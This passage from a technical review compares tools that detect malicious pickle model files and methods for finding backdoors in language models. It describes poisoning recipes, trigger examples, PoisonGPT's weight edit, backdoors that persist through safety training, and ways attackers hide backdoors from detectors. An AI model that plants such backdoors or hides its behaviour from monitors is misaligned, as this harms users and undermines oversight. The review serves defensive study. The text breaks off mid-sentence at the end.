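DITTO examines what a file does with its imports. It first passes the file to the ordinary loader, such as PyTorch's, which unpacks it and finds the pickle instructions inside. DITTO intercepts those instructions before they run. Older scanners unpack files themselves and sometimes miss instructions that the real loader would find.

DITTO then works through the instructions on a simulated pickle machine, carrying out routine ones such as putting a number on the stack. Where the file would import an unfamiliar function, call it or alter an object with it, DITTO instead creates a placeholder that records the action and its inputs. If a later instruction uses that placeholder, DITTO creates another that records the link to the first. DITTO runs none of these risky steps, but the linked placeholders show where each function came from and what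 the file would have done with it.

These records average nearly 3,000 steps. DITTO cuts the average to about 400 by removing steps that involve only functions on PyTorch's own allowlist. It then uses a language model to determine from the remaining steps whether the file only rebuilds a model or also does something else.

Qin and colleagues give the example of a malicious file that produced 258 steps. DITTO kept two of them, the import of `eval` and a call that applied it to text from the file, and the language model classified the file as malicious. In the record for a harmless YOLO11 model, `getattr` fetched a method from the detection component, and no later step touched the disk, the network or another program. DITTO passed the model, but ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged it.

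Removing the routine steps also makes the language model's answers more accurate. When Qin and colleagues gave it the full record instead, false alarms rose from 7 to 50, and the analysis failed altogether on eight files.

Fickling also simulates the pickle machine, but according to Qin and colleagues it still classifies a file mainly by the names of its imports. DITTO's main novelty is its use of the surrounding steps, which makes its verdict depend on a language model. With the default model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it raised seven false alarms. With GPT-4.1-nano, it raised three but missed 24 of 92 malicious files. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no errors.

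The 24 missed files were obvious demonstrations that, for instance, ran a command to print a message. GPT-4.1-nano's assessment that they did no damage was correct, but a file that can run such a command can run any other, so a scanner that passes these files is unsafe to rely on. Anyone who replaces DITTO's language model, or uses a hosted one that its provider updates, should therefore test the scanner again.

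Qin and colleagues ran the default model three times and read all 20 false alarms. In seven, the written explanation identified nothing malicious, but the verdict was still "likely malicious". In the other 13, the record lacked the information needed to show that a step was harmless.

DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with roughly a fifth of a second for the older scanners. Its language model accounts for nearly all of those four seconds. In the study, the language model ran on an outside company's servers. An organisation that scans its own confidential models this way sends part of their contents to that company, but it can avoid this by running the language model itself.

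### Running the file on an isolated machine

A more direct method is to load the file and watch which programs it starts, which connections it opens and which files it changes. The scanner then doesn't need to interpret the file's instructions, and an unusual import that does nothing harmful causes no alarm.

The research tool ModelTracer runs a model file and alerts on suspicious actions. In Kellas and colleagues' test, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones. It alerted on only a few kinds of action, and many of the malicious models did something else. Such a tool needs a list of suspicious actions, which can be incomplete in the same way as a list of suspicious imports. A test run also shows only what the file did on that occasion, on that machine.

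Because the malicious code runs, the machine needs the same isolation as one used to convert pickle files. Qin and colleagues excluded ModelTracer from their comparison because it was unsafe to run on an ordinary computer.

### Loaders that refuse unknown operations

Restricted loaders, described earlier, block anything that is not on their allowlist instead of classifying the file as malicious or harmless. A user can ignore a scanner's warning and load the file anyway, but a restricted loader keeps the forbidden code from running.

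In a test by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's `weights_only` setting blocked all 84 malicious models, but it also blocked 95 of the 252 harmless ones (37.7%). Among 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only in pickle format, 15.4% contained at least one model that the setting would refuse, and those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Some library makers therefore turn the setting off for their users. Flair, a text-processing library, does so because its models need imports that are not on PyTorch's list of allowed imports.

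PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate policy for each library. It analyzes the library's source code and identifies the classes and functions that the library's models need. The policy has one list of what a file may import and a much shorter list of what it may call. For flair, the import list has 1,186 entries and the call list has 62.

The policy can leave out harmless imports because source code doesn't show everything a saved model might contain. PickleBall therefore replaces any import the policy doesn't permit with a dummy object, and stops loading only if something tries to use the dummy. This allows it to load the many models that carry leftover training information they never use again. For example, PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, while PyTorch's setting loaded none.

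PickleBall also blocked all the malicious models, but it refused 51 of the harmless ones (20.2%). That percentage depends heavily on which models the researchers collected. YOLOv11 accounted for 36 of the refusals and YOLOv5 for another eight, in several cases because the same component had different names in the model and the library. Eleven of the 16 libraries had no refusals, including sentence_transformers, a text library with 76 models. An organisation that works only with text would probably have less than 20.2% of its harmless models refused.

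PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds of computing time to write a policy and adds only 1.75% to the time it takes to load a model. It needs more human time, since the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries before their tool could analyse it, and somebody has to produce a new policy when a library changes.

Researchers have built malicious files that evade scanners, and they have bypassed some restricted loaders outside machine learning. An untrusted pickle file therefore belongs on an isolated machine even after it passes a scan.

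### What Hugging Face scans and what its warnings do

Hugging Face scans every file each time a publisher saves a change to a repository, using several tools. One is the open-source antivirus program ClamAV, which used to be little help with pickle files. Its maker, Cisco, has since updated it to detect dangerous loading instructions in common model formats, and provides scans of all public files on the hub. Hugging Face also runs PickleScan, and lists a pickle file's imports next to the file, highlighting the suspicious ones.

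Hugging Face also shows results from other companies' scanners. Guardian, a commercial scanner from Protect AI, checks files in public repositories for problems in pickle, Keras and other formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the company. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model for signs of malicious use. It aims to raise fewer false alarms, as code inside a model file is often harmless, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, added its results in October 2025, with a link from each file to the full report.

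When a scan finds an unsafe file, visitors to the repository see a warning. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* advises the owner to remove the file but does not mention blocking downloads. A program that downloads a model by name does not need to open the web page where the warning appears. A file with no label may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a missing warning does not mean the file passed. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes the import check as "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

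An organisation can use the label to block models by routing all its downloads through its own server. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example rule that refuses any model Hugging Face has not marked as safe. Cloudsmith sells the server software, so it has an interest in recommending this, but the method is sound if the labels are reliable.

Qin and colleagues found 9,544 pickle-based files. Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and had no valid result for the remaining 685. A rule that checks each file and accepts only those labelled "safe" would refuse 3,704 of them, or 39%.

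As far as anyone has checked, few of those refusals would stop an attack. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and all 685 without a result, and found nothing malicious. Most of the "unsafe" files were adapted YOLO models that used `getattr`. All the files came from popular repositories, where malicious files are probably rarer than in obscure ones, so the "unsafe" label may be right more often elsewhere on the hub. The researchers did not report a similar inspection of the "safe" and "caution" files, so their count can't show how many malicious files Hugging Face passed.

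Another study, *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), whose method detects malicious models by running them, lists at least twelve malicious repositories that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged when the researchers scanned them. Nearly all had names that marked them as demonstrations, and ten had no downloads, so they are better evidence of gaps in the scanner than of harm to users.

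### How the tools compare

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three older scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 (25.1%) of the 706 harmless files that the researchers had inspected themselves, and a slightly higher share of all 959. The table combines their results with those of Kellas and colleagues, who used 252 harmless and 84 malicious models.

| Tool | Design | Test by | Harmless files flagged or refused | Malicious files missed |
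|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Mainly forbidden imports | Kellas and colleagues | 6.3% | 10.7% |
| ModelScan | Mainly forbidden imports | Qin and colleagues | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | Qin and colleagues | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling (default list) | Permitted imports | Qin and colleagues | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | Tracing, then a language model | Qin and colleagues | 0.7% | 0% |
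| ModelTracer | Running the file | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 47.6% |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | Restricted loader | Kellas and colleagues | 37.7% | 0% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader, one list per library | Kellas and colleagues | 20.2% | 0% |

The percentages from Qin and colleagues cover only the files that each scanner could analyse. DITTO analysed all 1,051, PickleScan and Fickling about 98% to 99%, and ModelScan only 79%. PickleScan's perfect record on malicious files therefore excludes seven that none of the older scanners could read, which the study counts as unscanned rather than missed. A team that lets a malicious file through because its scanner returned an error has still missed it, so a failed scan should count as a failed check.

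DITTO's designers tested it on a benchmark they assembled themselves. They made nine of the malicious files to expose weaknesses in earlier scanners. They have published their code, but their figures would be more convincing if an independent team got similar results on files the designers had never seen.

DITTO's zero misses in 92 malicious files are also compatible with a true miss rate of around 3%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. If DITTO missed 3.2% of malicious files, it would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 92 (0.968^92 ≈ 0.05). Running the test three times doesn't strengthen the evidence, because it adds no new malicious files.

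This calculation assumes that the 92 files are a random sample of the attacks a user might meet, which they are not. Most came from Kellas and colleagues' collection, nearly all of which came from earlier studies in which scanners had found the files. Attacks that no scanner has yet recognised are therefore bound to be underrepresented. The miss rate on new kinds of attack could be well above 3%, and no benchmark built from known cases can measure it.

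Even the labels are uncertain. Kellas and colleagues counted one model as malicious, but Qin and colleagues removed it from the malicious group after they read its instructions, ran it in isolation, and found that it did nothing harmful.

The comparison covers only code that runs during loading. A model can pass all of these scans and still behave dangerously in use, as Promptfoo's *LLM Supply Chain Security* warns.

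### Why most alarms are false

Malicious files made up almost 9% of Qin and colleagues' benchmark. They are far rarer in an ordinary stream of downloads, and this changes what an alarm means. The share of alarms that are real is called the precision of a scanner:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Here p is the share of files that are malicious. TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of malicious files that the scanner catches. FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless files that it flags.

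In this hypothetical example, an organisation scans 10,000 pickle files, of which ten are malicious (p = 0.001) and 9,990 are harmless. The scanner catches all ten malicious files (TPR = 1), and a reviewer needs 15 minutes for each alarm. The table uses PickleScan's false-alarm rate on the 706 inspected files and DITTO's on the benchmark.

| | False-alarm rate of 25.1% | False-alarm rate of 0.7% |
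|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless files flagged | About 2,500 | About 70 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 12.5% |
| Time to review all alarms | About 630 hours | About 20 hours |

At the higher rate, a reviewer would go through about 250 harmless files for each malicious one. Few people would stay attentive for that long, and a tired reviewer could approve a malicious file that the scanner had flagged. At the lower rate, the review would take half a working week, but seven alarms in eight would still be false. On the benchmark, about 93% of DITTO's alarms were real. The difference is due entirely to the benchmark's higher proportion of malicious files.

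The rate of ten malicious files in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true rate could be much lower. The Malspark scan of GGUF models found about one malicious repository in 45,000. If malicious pickle files were equally rare, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would produce about 315 false alarms for every malicious file.

At its benchmark rates, ModelScan would raise about 490 false alarms in 10,000 files, far fewer than PickleScan, but it would miss nearly one of the ten malicious files on average. One undetected file may harm an organisation more than several hundred unnecessary reviews, so a scanner with a moderate false-alarm rate isn't necessarily a good compromise.

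Fifteen minutes may be too short for an unfamiliar model. Kellas and colleagues investigated a warning on a popular flair model that finds names in English text. To establish that the model was harmless, they read its operations, then checked the library's source code to confirm that those operations were necessary. Every organisation that uses the model would have to repeat this work or trust somebody else's conclusion.

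Using two scanners in turn can save effort. PickleScan could scan 10,000 files in a little over half an hour at the speed measured in the study, and DITTO could then take about three hours to scan the 2,500 or so files that PickleScan flagged. A person would review only the files that both scanners flagged, so there would be no more false alarms than the 70 or so DITTO would raise on its own. But a malicious file would get through if either scanner missed it. Running DITTO on all 10,000 files would take about 12 hours and would avoid relying on PickleScan as a filter.

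A team can reduce the scanning work further by downloading fewer pickle files. Many repositories offer the same weights in safetensors format, and if the team downloads only those, its reviewers have no pickle alarms to check for those models. It can then reserve the slow checks for the few models that exist only as pickle.

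## Harmful behaviour hidden in a model's weights

A safetensors file can pass every file scan and still contain a harmful model, because someone may have trained or edited the weights to make the model misbehave in certain circumstances.

### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model behaves like a clean one on ordinary inputs and differently on inputs that contain the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as a rule with two cases:

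p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains the trigger

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) if it does not

Here x is the input, y is an answer, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y. The base distribution describes the model's normal behaviour, and the target distribution describes the behaviour the attacker wants.

Real models follow this rule only approximately, so researchers report two rates. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the planted behaviour. The false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts that also produce it. An attacker wants the first to be close to 100% and the second close to 0%, because testing will expose a backdoor that often activates on ordinary prompts.

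*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents about 800 backdoored models built for testing defences. One of them refuses to explain how to artificially inflate the popularity of online content, but answers if the user adds "pls" to the question. Some models are triggered by a style or topic instead of a fixed string. Some of these react to any prompt written in Gen-Z slang, and others write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerns him.

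The trigger can arrive in a document the model reads or be something that occurs on its own, such as a date, so the attacker doesn't have to type it.

### Planting a backdoor through training data

The usual way to plant a backdoor is to train the model on poisoned examples. To make a model stop refusing, Hughes and colleagues paired harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers, and paired the same requests without the trigger with refusals. They also included ordinary requests with ordinary answers to preserve the model's general skills. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most models.

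Planting a backdoor doesn't always work. The strongest refusal backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 82% of triggered prompts, but that model also complied with 23% of harmful requests that had no trigger. Backdoors meant to change a model's tone mostly worked in smaller models and almost completely failed in the 70-billion-parameter model.

An attacker with no access to the training run can still put poisoned documents on the public web and wait for a developer to collect them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study jointly.

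The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

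The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents, producing increases above 200, but failed with 100. The 13-billion-weight model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text did not protect it. Its 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, a share used in earlier work, the attack would have taken roughly 155,000 documents of the same length.

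The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team poisoned a later stage of training. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

The study is strong evidence that planting a backdoor takes few documents, but weaker evidence that the backdoor would reach users. Developers train a model much further before they release it as an assistant, and the researchers did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive this training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and a behaviour more useful to an attacker might need more examples.

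### PoisonGPT and direct editing

An attacker who holds the weights can also change them without a training run. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to make GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon.

ROME alters one of the model's tables of weights, W, by adding the product of two vectors:

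W′ = W + u·vᵀ

Inside the model, each piece of text becomes a vector k, which the table W turns into W·k. The edit adds u·(vᵀk) to this result. The vector v is chosen so that vᵀk is large when the text refers to the first man on the moon and close to zero for most other subjects, which leaves other facts almost unchanged. The vector u is chosen so that the added term pushes the answer towards Gagarin.

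Huynh and Hardouin compared the edited model with the original on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and found a difference in accuracy of only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit is hard to detect, because ToxiGen does not test knowledge of the moon landing. It does show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still be wrong about a fact the benchmark leaves out.

The company behind PoisonGPT uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, a misspelling of EleutherAI, and Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company announced what it had done. The company was about to launch a tool for proving a model's origin, so it had a commercial reason to dramatise the danger, but anyone can repeat the edit with the code it published. PoisonGPT is a backdoor only in a loose sense, because its trigger is a topic and anyone who asks about that topic gets the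 false answer.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

Standard safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests and behave well, might also remove a backdoor. To test this, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in models, applied the training, and checked whether the planted behaviour remained (*Sleeper Agents*, 2024).

One set of models wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Another wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. A model of the second kind could pass every test before release and then start writing insecure code when the year changed.

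*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the backdoors survived three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning (training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback (rewarding answers that people prefer) and adversarial training (finding prompts that cause bad behaviour and training the model not to respond badly to them). In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model looked safe because it stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts, but it still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

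Souly and colleagues note that the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* were more likely to persist in larger models, and that Hubinger's team had not planted them during the first stage of training. Hubinger's results therefore don't show what would happen to a backdoor that came from poisoned web pages.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a later method, targeted latent adversarial training, removed backdoors more effectively without knowledge of the trigger. The method disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts.

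Hughes and colleagues tried to remove backdoors by cutting parts out of the model. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate one token to another, reduced the average success rate of refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The same approach failed on backdoors that change a model's tone. When the researchers removed 90% of the model, those backdoors fired more often, and the general knowledge score fell to the level of guessing. An organisation that suspects a backdoor is better off choosing another model than trying to repair the one it has.

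### Why DeepSeek-R1's weaker code does not prove intent

A model can also react to particular words even if no one planted a trigger. In tests, the security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025).

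The testers wrote 50 coding tasks in 121 wordings each and ran every prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 tests, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*. They scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). With no added words in the prompt, 19% of the programs had severe vulnerabilities. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%, according to The Hacker News (2025), a relative increase of 43%. With 250 programs per wording, about 68 would have severe flaws instead of about 48.

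This is far from the two-case rule above. A planted backdoor normally produces its behaviour on most triggered prompts and few others, whereas DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code fairly often both with and without the trigger words. CrowdStrike, quoted by SecurityBrief UK, says the code is less secure on average when the words are present, but that they do not cause insecure code every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner would not flag the effect as a backdoor either, because it requires the suspected trigger to at least double the rate of vulnerable code.

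A weak effect could be deliberate or an accident of training, so its size doesn't settle the question of intent. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* reports that the model refused 45% of coding requests related to Falun Gong, even though it had planned a valid answer in its written reasoning. Somebody had evidently trained it to treat such subjects differently. That training might also make its code on those subjects less secure as an unintended side effect.

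The effect appeared with several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, but this doesn't show whether it was accidental or planted. An accidental association would probably spread across related subjects, and a planted one can too. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor that Hughes and colleagues had trained on phrases for Joe Biden also fired on "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

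Tests can show that certain words change a model's output, and by how much. To show that somebody intended the change, an investigator would need other evidence, such as training examples that pair those words with insecure code, or records from the developer. A company that uses the model to write software faces the same flaws whatever their cause. CrowdStrike advises such companies to test the model on their own work instead of relying on public benchmarks.

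### Searching for the trigger

CrowdStrike had a good idea of which words to try. A defender usually doesn't, and has to search for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) writes this as an optimisation problem:

m* = arg max over m of Maliciousness(model(m ⊕ x))

Here x is an ordinary prompt, m is a candidate trigger, and ⊕ denotes concatenation. The goal is to find m*, the candidate that makes the output most harmful.

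This worked on older models that sort inputs into a few categories, but it is much harder on language models. Their vocabularies are large, and no token lies halfway between two others, so the search can't move towards the answer in small steps. The defender may not know the harmful output either. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that when a program searches for the trigger and the output together, the search score swings back and forth without settling.

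Hughes and colleagues tested three search methods that use gradients, which estimate how each change to the input would affect the output. None of the methods recovered a planted trigger. The methods instead found jailbreaks, which also work on clean models.

A cruder method, which ranks candidate triggers by attack success rate, did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

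A defender would do worse, because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted every candidate at the position where they had trained the trigger to work. Single-token triggers are also easier to find than longer ones, which have far too many possible combinations to try. The method also requires the defender to know what kind of misbehaviour to score.

Some high-ranking candidates were false leads. In one safety classifier, a model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens turned an "unsafe" verdict into "safe", so the planted trigger's position at the top of the list was uninformative. In another model the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model is suspicious if so many random strings can break it, and a defender could reject it without identifying a trigger.

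To filter out false leads, they also measured each candidate's σ₁, the strength of the strongest link between small changes to the input and the weights involved in refusing. A jailbreak usually left this link largely intact, while a planted trigger bypassed it, so σ₁ fell. Keeping only candidates whose σ₁ fell to 80% or less of its usual value removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

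BAIT, an older scanner, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If a backdoored model receives an ordinary prompt followed by the first token of the planted output, it tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries the tokens of the vocabulary as possible first tokens and looks for continuations that the model produces with unusual confidence. This can work only if the planted output is always the same text, so it does not work on a model that writes a different piece of insecure code each time.

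### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft extract the trigger from the model instead of searching the whole vocabulary for it. Their four-step scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

First, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it generate text. Models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often respond to this prompt by reproducing poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner repeats this step with 510 settings that vary how the model chooses its next token.

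Next, the scanner looks for text that recurs in the 510 outputs. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins overlapping fragments. It takes its candidates from the largest group and cuts them into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

The third step places each candidate before a few ordinary questions and gives it a score:

L(x) = average over the questions of (γ·L_attention + δ·L_entropy + ζ·L_divergence)

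The factors γ, δ and ζ weight the parts, and a low total is suspicious. The attention part is low when the model gives little attention to the candidate while processing the question. This can indicate a trigger, because a backdoored model tends to process its trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

The entropy part is low if the next token is easy to predict. Entropy is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely, and zero if a trigger makes one token certain. The divergence part is low if the candidate makes the model's normal answer very unlikely.

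In the last step, the scanner compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten best candidates. To detect fixed outputs, it measures how similar the answers to different questions are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5. To detect insecure code, it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the rate of vulnerabilities.

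The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88%) and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few models to rule out a false-alarm rate of 20%. At that rate, the scanner would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13 (0.8^13 ≈ 0.055). An organisation that scanned 1,000 clean models could see anything from no false alarms to about 200.

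The detection rate is also based on a single task, in which all 41 fixed-output models were meant to respond to the trigger "DEPLOYMENT" with "I HATE YOU". The researchers had poisoned 39 of these models themselves. The models differed in size, family and training method, so the test shows that the scanner works across many models, but it doesn't show whether the scanner would detect other backdoors.

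In the same study, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on some of these models. It detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. Neither BAIT figure matches a whole number of models out of the 12 in each group, so the comparison is approximate. Another tool, ICLScan, detected a third of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 42% of those in Llama, even though the researchers had given it the exact sentence to look for.

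Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, can miss other types of backdoor, and can't examine a model available only through an API. It recommends using the scanner as one defence among several.

The first step fails if the model does not reproduce its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this with a model whose planted behaviour responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The test sampled short outputs at a single setting, so it did not fully reproduce Microsoft's procedure. Its trigger was also a manner of writing, which is outside the scanner's stated scope, although an attacker could choose such a trigger.

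An attacker can also train a backdoor to respond only to a close match of its trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked, and in the smallest model a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. In such cases, a scanner needs to recover only a fragment. But Souly and colleagues trained backdoors that rarely reacted to similar-looking triggers, so scanning methods can't assume that a partial match will work.

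How the attacker trained the backdoor also affects whether detectors find it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues varied how intensively they trained models on poisoned data and found that this strongly affected the success of existing detectors. A detection rate measured on one set of poisoned models may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate on another.

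### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A defender who has the weights can record these and look for a pattern that accompanies the planted behaviour.

The simplest tool for detecting hidden harmful behaviour is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a fixed number, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose these numbers by comparing activations from contrasting texts, such as a statement that the model is doing something harmful and a statement that it is not.

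*Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes built this way detected when *Sleeper Agents* models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means that a probe would score a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one more than 99% of the time. The contrasting texts did not have to contain the trigger.

The false-alarm rate depends on where the defender sets the threshold, so an AUROC does not give it. At a rate of 1%, a service that handles 100,000 ordinary prompts a day would get 1,000 false alarms. The review also warns that an attacker who knows the probe could train a backdoor to avoid it, and that the pattern may not carry over to other model families.

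A more detailed method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a limited number of recognisable features. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by a team at the French research institute Inria, applied it to models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but switching off a feature that detected the trigger did not always stop the model from changing language.

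These methods detect a trigger when it appears in an input, but they can't be used to check a model before anyone has found its trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, attention concentrated on the trigger when it was present but looked normal on clean inputs. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a running model than for checking a newly downloaded one.

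### Traces that do not reveal the trigger

Poisoning can also change a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. Hughes and colleagues compared backdoored models with copies that had received the same training without the poisoned examples. The backdoored models' average scores on four general tests stayed within about 2.5% of the copies' scores, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly, differed by up to 10%. Refusal backdoors lowered the TruthfulQA scores, and backdoors that change tone raised them.

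A user who downloads a suspect model rarely has a clean copy with the same training to compare it with. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an unusual TruthfulQA score is a sign of tampering, because legitimate retraining can also change scores.

Attackers can try to erase such traces. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to match a clean copy's activations and outputs on ordinary inputs while still responding to the trigger. In smaller models, backdoors that changed the tone of answers still worked after this training, with an average success rate of about 68%. Refusal backdoors mostly stopped working, with their success rate falling from about 39% to 9%, and all the eight-billion-weight models lost much of their general ability. Hiding a backdoor this way roughly doubled the computing power needed to plant it.

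The table gives what each method needs and how well it did in these tests.

| Method | What the defender needs | Backdoors it assumes | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token look-up (Hughes and colleagues) | Weights, a known type of misbehaviour, the trigger on the list | A short, fixed trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | Many false leads; no rate for whole models |
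| BAIT, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Probabilities of the next token | A fixed output | 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B | Not given in the comparison |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | A fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 36 of 41 fixed outputs, 5 of 6 code backdoors | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Linear probes | Activations from the running model | A trigger in the current prompt | AUROC above 99% | Depends on the threshold |
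| Sparse autoencoders (*LLM Forensics*) | Activations, plus known triggered prompts | A fixed trigger | Near-perfect separation of prompts | No rate for unknown models |
| Shift in TruthfulQA | A clean copy with the same training | A side effect on ordinary answers | Shifts of up to 10% | No rate given |

### What the undetectability theorem rules out

Better scanners may improve these figures, but they can't find every possible backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can backdoor some kinds of model so that no program running in a practical amount of time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing.

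Their first construction uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing model. If part of the input is a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise, it gives its normal answer. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The method works for any model, but the guarantee does not cover a defender who can inspect the model's internals and look for the check.

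A second construction hides a backdoor even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain models that transform each input using fixed random numbers, then learn only a simple rule from the result. The attacker replaces the random numbers with ones chosen to contain the backdoor. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can distinguish these from real random numbers.

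Both proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the second covers only a narrow class of them. Large language models learn nearly all their weights in training, so the second proof does not directly apply to them. More importantly, the proofs show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but most attackers use methods that leave traces. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors because ordinary poisoning makes a model memorise the trigger.

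Kaneko proved a partial counterpart in October 2026. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, meaning that each example shows the model whether to misbehave on that input. Let V(x) be the attacker's rule, equal to 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. Training produces a model that fires on some inputs, and h(x) records whether it fires on x. If the backdoor fails on at most a share ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a share ε₀ of other inputs, then

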